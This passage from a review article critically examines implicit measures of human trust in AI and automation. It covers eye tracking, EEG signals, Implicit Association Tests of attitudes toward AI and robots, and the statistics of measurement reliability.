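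The length of the drive is a simpler explanation. A car that creeps and stops takes longer to cover the same route, so its passengers have more time to make long fixations. A drive 75% longer would produce the whole increase without any change in how people looked at the road. The average fixation was shorter in the hesitant drive (549 milliseconds against 600). Participants also had no competing task, because the researchers told them to monitor the car throughout, so how much they looked depended partly on how well they followed instructions.

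Instructions matter even more in Tang and colleagues' experiment with 30 young men, who spent 32% of their looking time on the instrument area in a partly automated car and 7% in a fully automated one. The researchers had told the men to monitor a tablet beside the instruments in the partly automated car, and had moved the display to the windscreen in the fully automated one. The difference therefore reflects where the information was, and is weak evidence about trust.

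Tang and colleagues also compared people's trust before the drive with how their behaviour differed between the two cars. Trust did not significantly predict the difference in monitoring, in reaction time or in the ability to tell real hazards from harmless events. The three differences were also almost unrelated to each other, with no correlation above .14 in size. If they all reflected the same state of trust, they should have been correlated. However, the test was not very sensitive, because only correlations above about .36 are significant in a sample of 30, and each car presented just five real hazards.

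### Attention that eye trackers miss

People can attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. For example, a driver reading a tablet may notice brake lights at the edge of their vision. People can also look at something without attending to it, as when a loan officer stares at a recommendation while thinking about something else.

Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tested whether covert attention could reveal "healthy distrust", a careful attitude that stops short of rejecting the system. They reasoned that a wrongly labelled image might attract attention even if the viewer only vaguely senses that something is wrong. Such a suspicion would be hard to capture with a questionnaire.

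They used the Theory of Visual Attention, a mathematical model in which objects in view race for a place in short-term memory. A person has a total processing capacity, *C*, measured in objects per second (Hz), and divides it among the objects. If there are two objects, A and B, A receives a share *w* and B receives the rest, so A races at speed *Cw* and B at *C*(1 − *w*).

To estimate both quantities, the researchers showed two shapes that each flickered briefly, one slightly after the other, and asked which had flickered first. If A flickers *d* seconds before B, the model predicts:

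Chance of answering "A first" = 1 − (1 − *w*) × e^(−*Cwd*)

If both shapes flicker at once, *d* is zero and the chance of naming A first is *w*. A person who gives 60% of their attention to A will then name A first 60% of the time. Capacity determines how well people judge real delays. With attention evenly divided and a delay of 20 milliseconds, someone with a capacity of 100 Hz answers correctly 82% of the time, and someone with 50 Hz 70% of the time.

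The shapes were line drawings that belonged to type A or type B according to rules about their colour, outline and proportions. In a first experiment, 32 students judged the flickers and sometimes sorted the shapes. Peters and colleagues expected hard shapes to attract more attention, but when a hard red shape appeared with an easy blue one, the red shape received only 45% of the attention. The colours may have contributed, since blue stood out slightly more from the background. Either way, the method could detect a fairly small shift in attention.

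The researchers tested 51 students in the main experiment and excluded two of them. Each trial showed one label, which could be right for both shapes, for one or for neither. After judging the flickers, the students decided whether the label was right for each shape. When the label was right for only one shape, the other shape received half of the attention, with a 95% interval from 49% to 51%, which rules out all but a tiny average shift.

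Total capacity was slightly higher when both labels were right (112 Hz) than when both were wrong (106 Hz), but the interval for the difference includes zero (−2.1 to 14 Hz), and Peters and colleagues describe the evidence as anecdotal. The drop in capacity was also unrelated to how well people judged the labels (r = .04). Peters and colleagues conclude that visual attention is of limited use as an indicator of healthy distrust.

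The experiment was not a strong test of distrust, though. The students knew the labels did not come from an AI and only imagined that they did, so they had no system to distrust. The flickers came almost two seconds after the shapes appeared, so if an error had drawn the students' attention, it could have returned to normal by then. Peters and colleagues also asked about trust and distrust six times but did not analyse the answers in this paper, so the results do not show whether students who felt more distrust divided their attention differently.

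### Giving half the screen to an AI

Brain recordings can also measure attention, without relying on eye position. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes from the brain. *Measuring trust in AI with neural markers of cognitive offloading* (Feldmann-Wüstefeld, 2026) explains that these recordings are useful here because each half of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field. If a person handles one side of the screen and an AI handles the other, researchers can compare activity in the two halves of the brain to see which side the person is working on.

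In *Measuring Trust in Artificial Intelligence with the contralateral delay activity (CDA)* (Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, 2025), participants memorised items on one side of a screen and later reported whether one had changed. While a person keeps such items in mind, electrodes over the half of the brain opposite the items record a more negative voltage than electrodes over the other half. This difference, the contralateral delay activity, grows with the number of items the person remembers, up to the limit of their memory.

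In team trials, a simple algorithm that the researchers presented as an AI was responsible for the other side. When a question was about its side, the algorithm suggested an answer, which was right 90% of the time, and the participant confirmed or overruled it. A participant who leaves that side to the algorithm should have as large a CDA as someone working alone, but one who memorises both sides uses both halves of the brain, which makes the CDA smaller.

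A simplified example with three items on each side shows how this works. It assumes that the CDA is proportional to the difference in remembered items:

| What the participant does | Items from own side | Items from AI's side | Size of CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, or leaves the AI's side to the AI | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Memorises one item on the AI's side as a check | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Divides attention equally between the sides | 2 | 2 | 0 |
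| Gets tired and forgets one of their own items | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The CDA was generally smaller in team trials than when people worked alone, which Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese interpret as some distrust of the algorithm. The second and fourth rows show that tiredness could produce the same result as distrust. Researchers can partly tell the two apart from answers about the participant's own side, which get worse with tiredness. But participants who check the other side may also make more mistakes on their own side if they run out of room in memory.

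When the algorithm became less accurate in a second experiment, the CDA fell. After the algorithm recovered, the CDA recovered in only some participants. *Implicit neural measures of trust in artificial intelligence* likewise reports that the CDA rose, fell and rose again with an AI's reliability. The CDA stayed below that of people working alone, which the researchers suggest shows lingering mistrust. But the first experiment found the same gap with an algorithm whose accuracy never dropped, so the gap need not be a reaction to past failures. People with spare memory can sensibly monitor a partner that is wrong 10% of the time.

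In the 2025 experiment, the CDA results contradicted participants' self-reports. Those who reported the most trust had the smallest CDA in team trials, which should mean that they left the least to the algorithm. Perhaps those who memorised both sides saw that the algorithm was usually right, and trusted it for that reason. If so, the CDA measures how much people check the algorithm, which they may do because they distrust it but which can also increase their trust.

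Wiese and Feldmann-Wüstefeld (2026) moved from studying memory to studying attention in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence with the N2pc component*. The N2pc is a brief negative voltage over the half of the brain opposite an object, about a quarter of a second after the object appears. It is larger when a person pays more attention to the object. *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention* (Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants searched for a line and reported which way it pointed. In some trials, an algorithm suggested the answer and they confirmed or overruled it.

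The N2pc was largest when people worked alone, smaller with an unreliable algorithm and smallest with a reliable one. People therefore seem to have searched less when they expected the algorithm to be right, but never stopped searching altogether. A small N2pc indicates that people are leaving more to the AI, whereas a small CDA indicates the opposite.

Both measures are closer to measuring reliance than trust, because they show how much of a task people leave to the AI. *Neural correlates of trust in human-AI interaction*, a project summary from Germany's main research funder, the DFG, infers "how much humans trust the AI" directly from how much they offload. It also criticises behavioural measures because they cannot assess trust as an attitude and are affected by workload and perceived risk. Offloading has the same problems, since a tired participant may leave more to an AI even if they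 distrust it.

### Brain responses to an algorithm's mistakes

Other brain measures concern surprise at errors. Researchers average many short stretches of EEG that follow the same kind of event, which cancels out random activity and leaves the typical response, called an event-related potential. When people press the wrong button in a fast task, a negative voltage appears over the front of the head after about 50 milliseconds, followed by a positive one after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Similar responses can appear when people watch someone else make a mistake. If people expect a trusted algorithm to be right, its mistakes might produce larger responses.

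In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), 21 people watched algorithms perform a flanker task, which involves identifying the middle symbol in a row while ignoring those beside it. The early negative brain response appeared after the algorithms' errors but did not depend on how reliable the algorithm was. The positive response was larger when the algorithm that erred was usually right 90% of the time rather than 60%, and it was larger in people who reported more trust.

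Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, ran a similar experiment with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Participants saw the letter S or H and then a simulated algorithm's answer. They watched four blocks of 160 trials, in which the algorithm was right 60% or 90% of the time and was either equally good with both letters or better with one. After each block they rated their trust from 1 to 5. The results differed from those of 2018:

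| Response to the algorithm's errors | Present? | Larger with the 90% algorithm? | Correlations with trust in the four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early negative response (125–175 ms) | No | No | −.24 to .12 |
| Positive response (200–250 ms) | Yes | No | −.31 to .08 |
| Late positive response (500–700 ms) | Yes | Yes | −.49 to .02 |

One of the twelve correlations with trust was significant. In one of the 60% blocks, people with a smaller late response reported more trust (r = −.49). Stites and colleagues suggest that these people paid less attention to the errors, so the errors reduced their trust less. But the published p-value of .032 matches a two-sided test that corrects for only two comparisons. It rises to about .06 when corrected for the four blocks and about .19 when corrected for all twelve correlations. The correlation is also in the opposite direction from the 2018 result, which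 linked larger responses to more trust, and involves a different part of the signal.

The experiment could easily have missed other correlations. With 24 people, a true correlation of .30 would be significant in only about three experiments out of ten.

In this experiment the questionnaire was also more sensitive than the brain signals. Trust ratings in the balanced blocks differed by about 1.3 standard deviations between the 60% and 90% algorithms, while the late brain response to errors differed by about 0.6. When the less reliable algorithm was better with one letter, people reported more trust in its answers for that letter, but none of the three brain responses differed between the letters. The opposite pattern, a difference in brain responses without one in ratings, would suggest hidden influence.

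Stites and colleagues think the late response may be a form of the P300, a brain response to rare or unexpected events. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time makes fewer errors, so each one is more surprising. Surprise depends on what people expect of a system, so it could track one part of trust. But the participants only watched and lost nothing when the algorithm was wrong, so they lacked the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. Stites and colleagues propose studying answers that are unexpected but correct. If those produce an equally large late response, the response reflects surprise whether or not the system has failed.

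### The problem with validating gaze against questionnaires

Researchers have mostly validated gaze measures by showing that they agree with self-reports. Stapel and colleagues note that ratings have served as the ground truth for measuring trust, and Li and colleagues use them this way. For *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset for training models to estimate trust from signals such as gaze and heart rate, people in a driving simulator rated their trust from 1 to 10 at 17 moments. Researchers often validate brain measures the same way. In *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception*, 50 people used an AI to spot deceptive speech, and the researchers looked for brain rhythms that correlated with self-reported trust.

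This approach works for estimating people's answers without interrupting them to ask, but it cannot show that gaze reveals trust or distrust that people fail to report. Suppose that among 200 drivers, those who glance at the road less also report more trust, and that this agreement is the only evidence that glances measure trust. If another group glances at the road more but reports the same trust as the first, the researcher has no grounds for believing the glances over the answers.

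For example, in Li and colleagues' experiment, participants' fixations were longer when the car drove hesitantly, but their trust ratings gave no good evidence that hesitant driving reduced trust. If the ratings are the ground truth, the longer fixations need another explanation. The fixations can be evidence of distrust that the ratings missed only if the ratings are not the ground truth.

The measures also often disagree when they are only weakly related. The strongest correlation that the pedestrian study found for gaze at approaching cars was −.34. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of that size means that about 39% of people would look at the cars more than average while reporting above-average trust, or less than average while reporting below-average trust. A researcher who treated every such mismatch as hidden trust or distrust would find many cases, even if most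 of the mismatches came from measurement error and from reasons for looking that are unrelated to trust.

When two measures of trust conflict, researchers need independent evidence to tell which is right. They could test whether glances predict which drivers later take back control, among drivers who gave the same trust rating. The CDA and N2pc experiments use a different kind of independent evidence: the researchers set the algorithm's reliability and checked whether the signal changed with it. The signals do respond to reliability, but people can adjust how much they check an unreliable partner without changing their general attitude to it. When the participants who reported the most trust had the smallest CDA, the algorithm's known reliability therefore could not show whether their answers or their brain signals were the better guide to their trust.

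## Association tests of attitudes to machines

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures people's attitudes to a whole category, such as "robots" or "AI", from how fast they sort words and pictures. Pauses, glances and brain responses, by contrast, come from people who are using or watching a particular system. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the IAT in 1998, and psychologists have used it mostly to study prejudice against social groups. They have argued about it since then, so researchers know far more about its strengths and weaknesses than about those of other implicit measures.

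### How the test works

The test assumes that people respond faster when they use one key for two things they associate with each other. Someone who thinks badly of AI should respond faster when AI shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words.

Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users’ Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, used five pictures of AI, such as a driverless car and a delivery drone, and five of people doing the same jobs. They added five pleasant words, such as "joyful", and five unpleasant ones, such as "nasty". Participants sorted these with two keys in seven blocks:

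| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Humans | AI | Practice |
| 2 | 20 | Good | Bad | Practice |
| 3 | 20 | Humans or good | AI or bad | Practice |
| 4 | 40 | Humans or good | AI or bad | Scored |
| 5 | 20 | Bad | Good | Practice |
| 6 | 20 | Humans or bad | AI or good | Practice |
| 7 | 40 | Humans or bad | AI or good | Scored |

Other participants had the two pairings in the opposite order or on opposite sides, so that practice did not favour either pairing. The score, called *D*, compares the two scored blocks:

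*D* = (mean time when AI shares a key with "good" − mean time when AI shares a key with "bad") / standard deviation of all times in both blocks

Suppose that the loan officer takes a very short version with four responses per block:

- **AI with "bad":** 500, 600, 700 and 1,000 milliseconds (mean 700)
- **AI with "good":** 600, 700, 800 and 1,100 milliseconds (mean 800)

The means differ by 100 milliseconds and the standard deviation of all eight times is 207, so *D* is about 0.48. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow people from getting extreme scores just because their times are longer and more spread out.

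Fietta and colleagues count any score above 0.2 as a negative attitude to AI. But the score is relative, because every trial in the scored blocks compares AI with humans. Someone who scores above 0.2 might dislike AI, have no opinion of it, or like it but like humans more.

### Do people secretly dislike AI?

Fietta and colleagues gave this test to 829 people online and also asked them for their opinion of AI on a five-point scale. About 70% gave a positive opinion, while 77% had a negative attitude according to the IAT. The published figures are enough to work out how the two results combined:

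| Stated opinion of AI | Negative on the IAT | Neutral on the IAT | Positive on the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (584 people) | 439 (75%) | 107 | 38 |
| Neutral (194 people) | 158 (81%) | 26 | 10 |
| Negative (51 people) | 42 (82%) | 6 | 3 |

The two results disagreed for 723 people, or 87%. Fietta and colleagues take this as a sign of "unconscious and innate biases" against AI.

In the table, the two measures agreed for 106 people, but given the totals, they would have agreed for about 108 if they were unrelated. Fietta and colleagues don't report a direct correlation, but scoring the three categories as −1, 0 and 1 gives one of about .06, which is not significantly different from zero. The test results therefore predicted almost nothing about what people would say, and the 87% mainly reflects where each scale puts its neutral point.

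The two measures also differed in subject, since the question was about AI in general, while the test compared AI with people whose jobs it might take, including a war drone with a soldier. Someone who admires AI but would rather have a human deliver their pizza would count as having contradictory attitudes. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the measures were poorly matched and that pictures of AI replacing people may have affected the results.

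Still, the scores reflected more than chance. People who worked in AI were more positive than others on both measures, and occupation explained slightly more of the variation in IAT scores (3.2%) than in stated opinions (1.9%). This is consistent with the test partly measuring attitudes to AI, although people in the field may also have been more used to such pictures.

### Robots, avatars and two cultures

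*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) compared Japanese and Dutch participants in two experiments. Of the 669 people recruited, only 320 completed both the IAT and a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. More Japanese than Dutch participants dropped out, which makes the comparison between countries less certain.

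Participants took one IAT with robots and humans and another with avatars (computer-generated figures) and humans. On average, they slightly preferred humans, scoring about 0.26 on the robot test and 0.31 on the avatar test. Diana and colleagues conclude that the two cultures differed in their explicit attitudes but not their implicit ones.

Neither part of this conclusion is well supported. Dutch participants gave more negative answers than Japanese participants about robots' emotions in the first experiment and about interacting with robots in the second, but neither difference appeared in both experiments. On the robot IAT, the Dutch average in the first experiment was 0.33 and the Japanese average 0.19, a significant difference in a simple comparison (p < .01). Diana and colleagues found no difference because they analysed the robot and avatar scores together and adjusted for age and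 education. In the second experiment, the Japanese average was higher, at 0.29 compared with 0.25 for the Dutch.

Among the Dutch, people who answered the three parts of the questionnaire more negatively also preferred humans over robots more strongly on the IAT (r = .23 to .31). Among the Japanese, these correlations were close to zero. The questionnaire did not correlate with the avatar IAT in either country, perhaps because it asked only about robots.

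Smaller studies have found even less agreement between implicit and explicit measures. *Implicit Attitudes Toward Robots* (Sanders, Schafer and colleagues, 2016) also found a preference for humans over robots, and Diana and colleagues report that its implicit and explicit measures were uncorrelated. *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (Koch, 2017) found a weak negative relation between the two among 53 people. With so few people, two unrelated measures will often correlate at −.2 or +.2 by chance, so this result does not show that people who say they like robots secretly dislike them.

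### Trust in an X-ray screening aid

If IAT scores and questionnaires are only weakly related, the IAT could be useless, or it could add information that questionnaires lack. *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) examined whether the IAT helps predict trust in a particular system. Participants took an IAT about automation and answered questions about their general propensity to trust machines. They then screened X-ray images with an automated aid whose performance was clearly good, ambiguous or clearly poor at different stages.

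The IAT scores and the propensity to trust were not significantly correlated. When the aid's performance was ambiguous, each independently predicted trust in the aid, so people with a more positive implicit attitude trusted it more than others with the same propensity to trust. When the aid made obvious errors, the two measures interacted, and people who scored high on both trusted it more.

This is evidence of incremental validity, but only over one questionnaire. That questionnaire measured a general willingness to trust machines, which is different from liking them, so asking people directly how much they liked automation might have improved the prediction just as much. The trust that Merritt and colleagues predicted was also self-reported, so the IAT did not reveal any trust that people had failed to report.

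Merritt and colleagues suggest that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. That is possible, but a relation between IAT scores and trust does not test it, since someone who trusts the aid because they generally like machines might be able to say so.

Later research fits the finding that implicit attitudes matter most when people can't easily judge a system's performance. Turel and Kalhan (2023) used the IAT in two studies with 675 and 317 people. Those with a stronger implicit bias against AI were less willing to rely on an algorithm's advice, but the bias mattered less once they had learned how well the algorithm performed. Bossler, Noeltner and Kroenung (2025), in *Formation and Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward IS*, found only twelve papers on implicit attitudes in leading information systems journals and conferences, including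 this one.

### How stable the scores are

An attitude to a category like "robots" should change little from month to month, so people who repeat the IAT should get similar scores. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2020) puts the average correlation between two sittings at about .50. *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures* (Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues, 2017) reports average correlations of .54 for implicit measures and .75 for matching questionnaires when the same people were tested one to two months apart.

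A correlation of .50 is too low for classifying individuals. In the Japanese–Dutch experiments, robot scores averaged about 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. People who scored 0.58, a clear preference for humans, would average 0.42 the second time, and about one in six of them would fall below 0.15, Diana and colleagues' threshold for any preference for humans. The average of a large group is much more stable because random variation in individual scores largely cancels out.

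### How well the scores predict behaviour

Three large meta-analyses have examined whether IAT scores predict behavior. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman et al., 2009) covered many subjects, from racial prejudice to consumer choices. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell et al., 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik et al., 2019) combined 217 reports with 36,071 participants.

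| Meta-analysis | Average correlation between IAT and behaviour | How questionnaires compared |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues | .27 | Better overall (.36), worse for behaviour towards Black and white people (.12 against .24 for the IAT) |
| Oswald and colleagues | .14 | About as good |
| Kurdi and colleagues | .10 | Each measure predicted something the other did not |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers chose different evidence. Greenwald and colleagues also counted judgments and physiological responses as outcomes. Defenders of the IAT object that Oswald and colleagues included outcomes that nobody had good reason to expect it to predict.

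Even the highest of these correlations predicts an individual's behaviour only weakly. If the correlation is .14, about 54% of people who score above the median on the test will also be above the median in the behaviour, and if it is .27, about 59% will, compared with 50% by chance.

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) reply that small effects add up when they influence many people, or the same people many times. A bank that handles a million applications might care about a bias that slightly affects each decision, even if no test could identify the officers responsible. Hehman, Flake and Calanchini (2018) found that American police used lethal force against Black people more disproportionately in areas where white residents had higher average implicit bias scores. This doesn't show that the bias caused the violence, because such areas may differ in many other ways.

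Defenders also argue that many studies match the test poorly to the behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of .37 in studies with several favourable features, and only .02 in the rest. One of these features was that the behaviour, like the test, compared two groups. By this logic, an IAT that compares AI with humans should be better at predicting whether the loan officer prefers advice from an AI or a colleague than whether they accept a given recommendation.

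The IAT also tends to predict behaviour best when it correlates highly with questionnaires. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it to find hidden attitudes, because those attitudes would appear where the test and the questionnaire disagree.

### Whether changing the scores changes behaviour

If the associations behind an IAT score cause behaviour, changing them should change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures shifted scores on the IAT and similar tests, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but these shifts did not lead to corresponding changes in behaviour.

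The result is stronger evidence against a large causal role than against a small one. If a procedure shifts scores by 0.3 standard deviations and the whole correlation of .14 is causal, behaviour should change by only about 0.04 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 9,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Most of the studies also used one short session, which may have changed how people performed on the test without changing their attitudes.

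Turel and Kalhan's findings cast doubt on a proposal by Merritt and colleagues to use implicit attitudes as a "lever" to bring users' trust into line with how well a system works. The findings suggest that showing people how the system performs would be a more promising approach.

### One attitude or two

Psychologists still disagree about what the IAT measures. Some early theories held that people store two separate attitudes to the same thing, a conscious one and a stable, largely unconscious one. Bossler and colleagues explain that most researchers have moved away from this idea. In the models that replaced it, a single memory can produce both a quick reaction and a considered judgment. For example, a person once bitten by a dog may flinch at a friendly one while sincerely believing that most dogs are harmless.

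People also seem to know more about their quick reactions than the early theories implied. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn, Judd and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own IAT results for several social groups, and their predictions were quite accurate. So a low score for AI is not evidence that someone is unaware of disliking it.

In *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct*, Schimmack (2021) argues that the test measures the same attitudes as questionnaires, but with more error. If implicit attitudes were distinct from self-reported ones, implicit tests should agree with one another more closely than with questionnaires. Schimmack finds little evidence that they do, and estimates that only about 20% of the variation in scores on the race version of the test reflects racial preferences. For the version that measures political orientation,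 which people rarely hide, the estimate is 64%.

Bar-Anan and Vianello (2018) studied 24,015 people who took several kinds of implicit test and found that a model with separate implicit and explicit attitudes fitted the data better than a model with one attitude. Schimmack reanalysed several such studies, including this one, and attributed most of the apparent difference between implicit and explicit attitudes to features of the tests themselves.

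How much an item stands out can be a serious source of error in association tests. In an experiment by Rothermund and Wentura (2004), people responded faster when insects shared a key with pleasant words and meaningless strings of letters shared one with unpleasant words than with the reverse pairing, though they probably did not like insects. Rothermund and Wentura argue that strange or negative items stand out, and that people find the task easier when the items that stand out share a key. Pictures of war drones and driverless cars may also stand out beside pictures of people, which could raise scores for bias against AI even among people who have nothing against it.

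Caution can also affect the scores. Klauer, Voss and colleagues (2007) fitted the drift-diffusion model to IAT responses and found that changes in how fast people gathered evidence reflected the attitude being tested, while changes in caution reflected a more general way of approaching such tests.

*Reproducibility of Implicit Association Test (IAT)* (2023) supports Schimmack's position. It describes an analysis of 6,855 people in which IATs about self-harm, suicide and death added less than 2% to the prediction of suicidal thoughts after researchers accounted for self-reports. But the suicidal thoughts were also self-reported, at about the same time, which gave questionnaires an advantage because people who play down their difficulties in one answer are likely to do so in another.

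The studies of robots and AI can't settle the dispute. For the Dutch participants, the highest correlation between the robot IAT and the questionnaire was .31. If the reliabilities are .50 for the IAT and about .70 for the questionnaire, correcting for random error raises the correlation to about .52. That is far below the perfect correlation expected if both measured a single attitude and differed only in random error. But the questionnaire asked about nervousness around robots, while the IAT compared robots with people, so the results could differ even if each person had only one attitude to robots.

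### From categories to particular systems

An implicit association test (IAT) about robots measures attitudes to machines in general, while people usually decide whether to trust a particular one. In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, participants worked with robots that behaved reliably or unreliably, and their questionnaire answers about trust varied with the robots' reliability. The IAT showed reservations about trusting a robot over a human, but a researcher can't infer from a general reservation which of the robots someone trusts. Similarly, a loan officer could have a poor opinion of AI and still trust a system that has been right about the last hundred applicants.

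Researchers can narrow the categories in an association test to specific machines. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) adapted the test to two remotely piloted robots. A test like this can show which of two machines people prefer, but people could still distrust both. Like a questionnaire, it also interrupts their work.

The IAT's low stability is not direct evidence against using pauses and glances, because these concern the system in use. If the loan officer pauses longer after the system makes a mistake, the change may correctly reflect lower trust. A large change in their attitude to "AI" within a month would be more surprising. The IAT's correlations with behaviour don't apply to pauses and glances either, since most of them concern prejudice against social groups.

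The IAT may also have less of an advantage over questionnaires in studies of AI than in studies of race. People have strong reasons to hide racial prejudice, but most can say that they dislike AI without embarrassment. An employee may still hide dislike of a system that their manager has just bought.

Researchers should still test pauses and glances for incremental validity over questionnaires, as they should IAT scores. They should also be wary of treating a change in pauses or glances as a change in behaviour. For example, moving the "accept" button closer to the recommendation could shorten bank officers' pauses without leading them to accept more recommendations.

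## How repeatable the measures are

The IAT's retest correlation of about .50 makes it a poor guide to any one person's attitude, but researchers rarely even know the retest correlation for pauses, glances or acceptance rates. If the loan officer hesitates longer than a colleague over the AI system's advice today, nobody can say how likely that is to happen again next week.

### True differences and error

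Psychologists usually assume that each score is a true value plus random error, which turns the definition of reliability into a formula:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose that officers' usual pauses have a variance of 0.4 (in seconds squared), and that their averages in a single session vary around those usual pauses with a variance of 0.6. The reliability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = .40. It would rise to .57 if the error variance were halved, or if the error variance stayed the same and the variance between officers doubled.

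Nobody can observe true values, so researchers estimate reliability by measuring people more than once. For a split-half estimate, they might correlate officers' average pauses on odd-numbered applications with those on even-numbered ones, then adjust the result up because each half contains only half the trials. For a test-retest estimate, they repeat the whole measurement on another day. Real change between the two days is then counted as error, so a low figure may mean only that officers' trust changed.

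Split-half and retest reliability can differ a lot. In *Objective pupillometry shows that perceptual styles covary with autistic-like personality traits*, gaze scores were consistent within a session but much less so between two experiments with the same 24 people. A measure of pupil size had the lowest split-half reliability and the highest retest reliability, so it was noisy but reflected something stable about each person. High split-half reliability alone is therefore not enough to treat a signal as a lasting characteristic.

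### How many trials a score needs

Averaging over more trials cancels out more of the random error. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a score when researchers multiply the number of trials by *n*:

new reliability = *n* × old reliability / (1 + (*n* − 1) × old reliability)

If 40 applications give a reliability of .40, then 240, six times as many, would give 6 × .40 / (1 + 5 × .40) = .80. The officer would have to judge 540 applications to reach .90. A single pause would have a reliability of less than .02.

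The formula assumes that the extra trials are like the first ones. Over 240 applications, officers get tired and learn how good the system is, so the later pauses may reflect a different state. More trials in one session also can't remove differences between days. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports data from more than 250 people who did a set of tasks over several days, and concludes that researchers may need more than one session to measure a stable trait.

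A better-designed task can sometimes produce reliable scores with fewer trials. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* added a feature to standard attention tasks that encouraged people to process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable individual scores in under 100 trials per task.

### The reliability paradox

Experimenters often call an effect reliable when it appears in nearly every study. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) points out that such an effect can be unreliable in the statistical sense, meaning that it doesn't rank people consistently. An effect replicates easily if it is about the same size in everyone, but then people's true scores hardly differ, and most of the variation in their measured scores is error.

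The Stroop effect is a good example. People take longer to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour, and one large project replicated this in every attempt. Hedge and colleagues measured this and other well-known effects in three groups of 42 to 62 students, who did the same tasks twice, about three weeks apart. The "cost" in the table is how much longer people take when a task contains conflicting information:

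| Score | Typical error in one person's score | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Faster response to a large letter than to the small letters that form it | 24 ms | 0 |
| Flanker cost | 15 ms in both groups | .40 and .57 |
| Stroop cost | 21 and 24 ms | .60 and .66 |
| Average time on easy flanker trials | 24 and 20 ms | .74 and .69 |
| Five scales of an impulsivity questionnaire | Not in milliseconds | .70 to .91 |

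The advantage for large letters was highly robust, but the size of a person's advantage did not predict its size three weeks later. The reliability estimate of zero comes from about 40 students and has a 95% interval up to .29, so the true reliability may be slightly higher but is almost certainly poor.

The Stroop cost was more reliable than the flanker cost, even though it contained more error, because people differed more in it. Leaving practice effects aside, the first group's figures imply that true flanker costs varied between people by roughly 12 milliseconds and true Stroop costs by roughly 26. These scores also came from far more data than most studies of AI collect, since each student completed 240 flanker trials per condition in each session.

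### Why subtracting a baseline can backfire

Average response times were more reliable than the costs that Hedge and colleagues calculated from them. This is a problem for research on trust, because a raw pause depends heavily on how fast someone reads and decides in general. To isolate the effect of the AI system, a researcher would naturally subtract an officer's average pause without the system from their average pause with it. If both averages vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is:

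(average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If each score has a reliability of .80 and the two scores correlate at .70, the difference between them has a reliability of only (.80 − .70) / (1 − .70) = .33. Slow officers are slow in both conditions, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the true differences between people but leaves the errors in both scores.

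Low reliability may explain why, in Tang and colleagues' driving experiment, three measures of how people's behaviour changed between two automated cars were almost unrelated. All three were difference scores. If each had a reliability of .33, a true correlation of .40 between two of them would appear as about .13, and the largest correlation observed was .14. The three measures could still reflect different states, but their weak correlations aren't good evidence that they do.

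### Replies based on hierarchical models

Some researchers reply that these low figures partly reflect how psychologists calculate scores. Averaging hundreds of responses into one score per person mixes true differences between people with variation from trial to trial. A hierarchical model separates the two and can estimate what the retest correlation would be with unlimited trials per person. For Hedge and colleagues' Stroop data, the ordinary retest correlation is .55 and the model's estimate is .72.

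*Hierarchical-Model Insights for Planning and Interpreting Individual-Difference Studies of Cognitive Abilities* proposes describing a task by a signal-to-noise ratio, which does not depend on the number of trials. Suppose that people's true effects have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds and that one person's responses vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. The ratio is 0.15, but the reliability of an ordinary difference score would rise from about .31 with 40 trials per condition to .73 with 240. Two studies could therefore report very different reliabilities for the same task because one used more trials.

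In a later commentary, Hedge asked whether hierarchical models resolve the concern about reliability. They do so only partly when there are few trials. With about 48 Stroop trials per condition in each session, the model estimates a retest correlation of .31, with a 95% interval from −.32 to .82. This interval reflects the uncertainty better than the one around the ordinary correlation of .10, which wrongly excludes the full-data value of .55, but it hardly narrows down the answer. The model also pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. This makes the estimates more accurate overall, but it doesn't change how people rank if everyone has the same number of equally noisy trials and the model includes only one task.

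### Weak correlations with questionnaires

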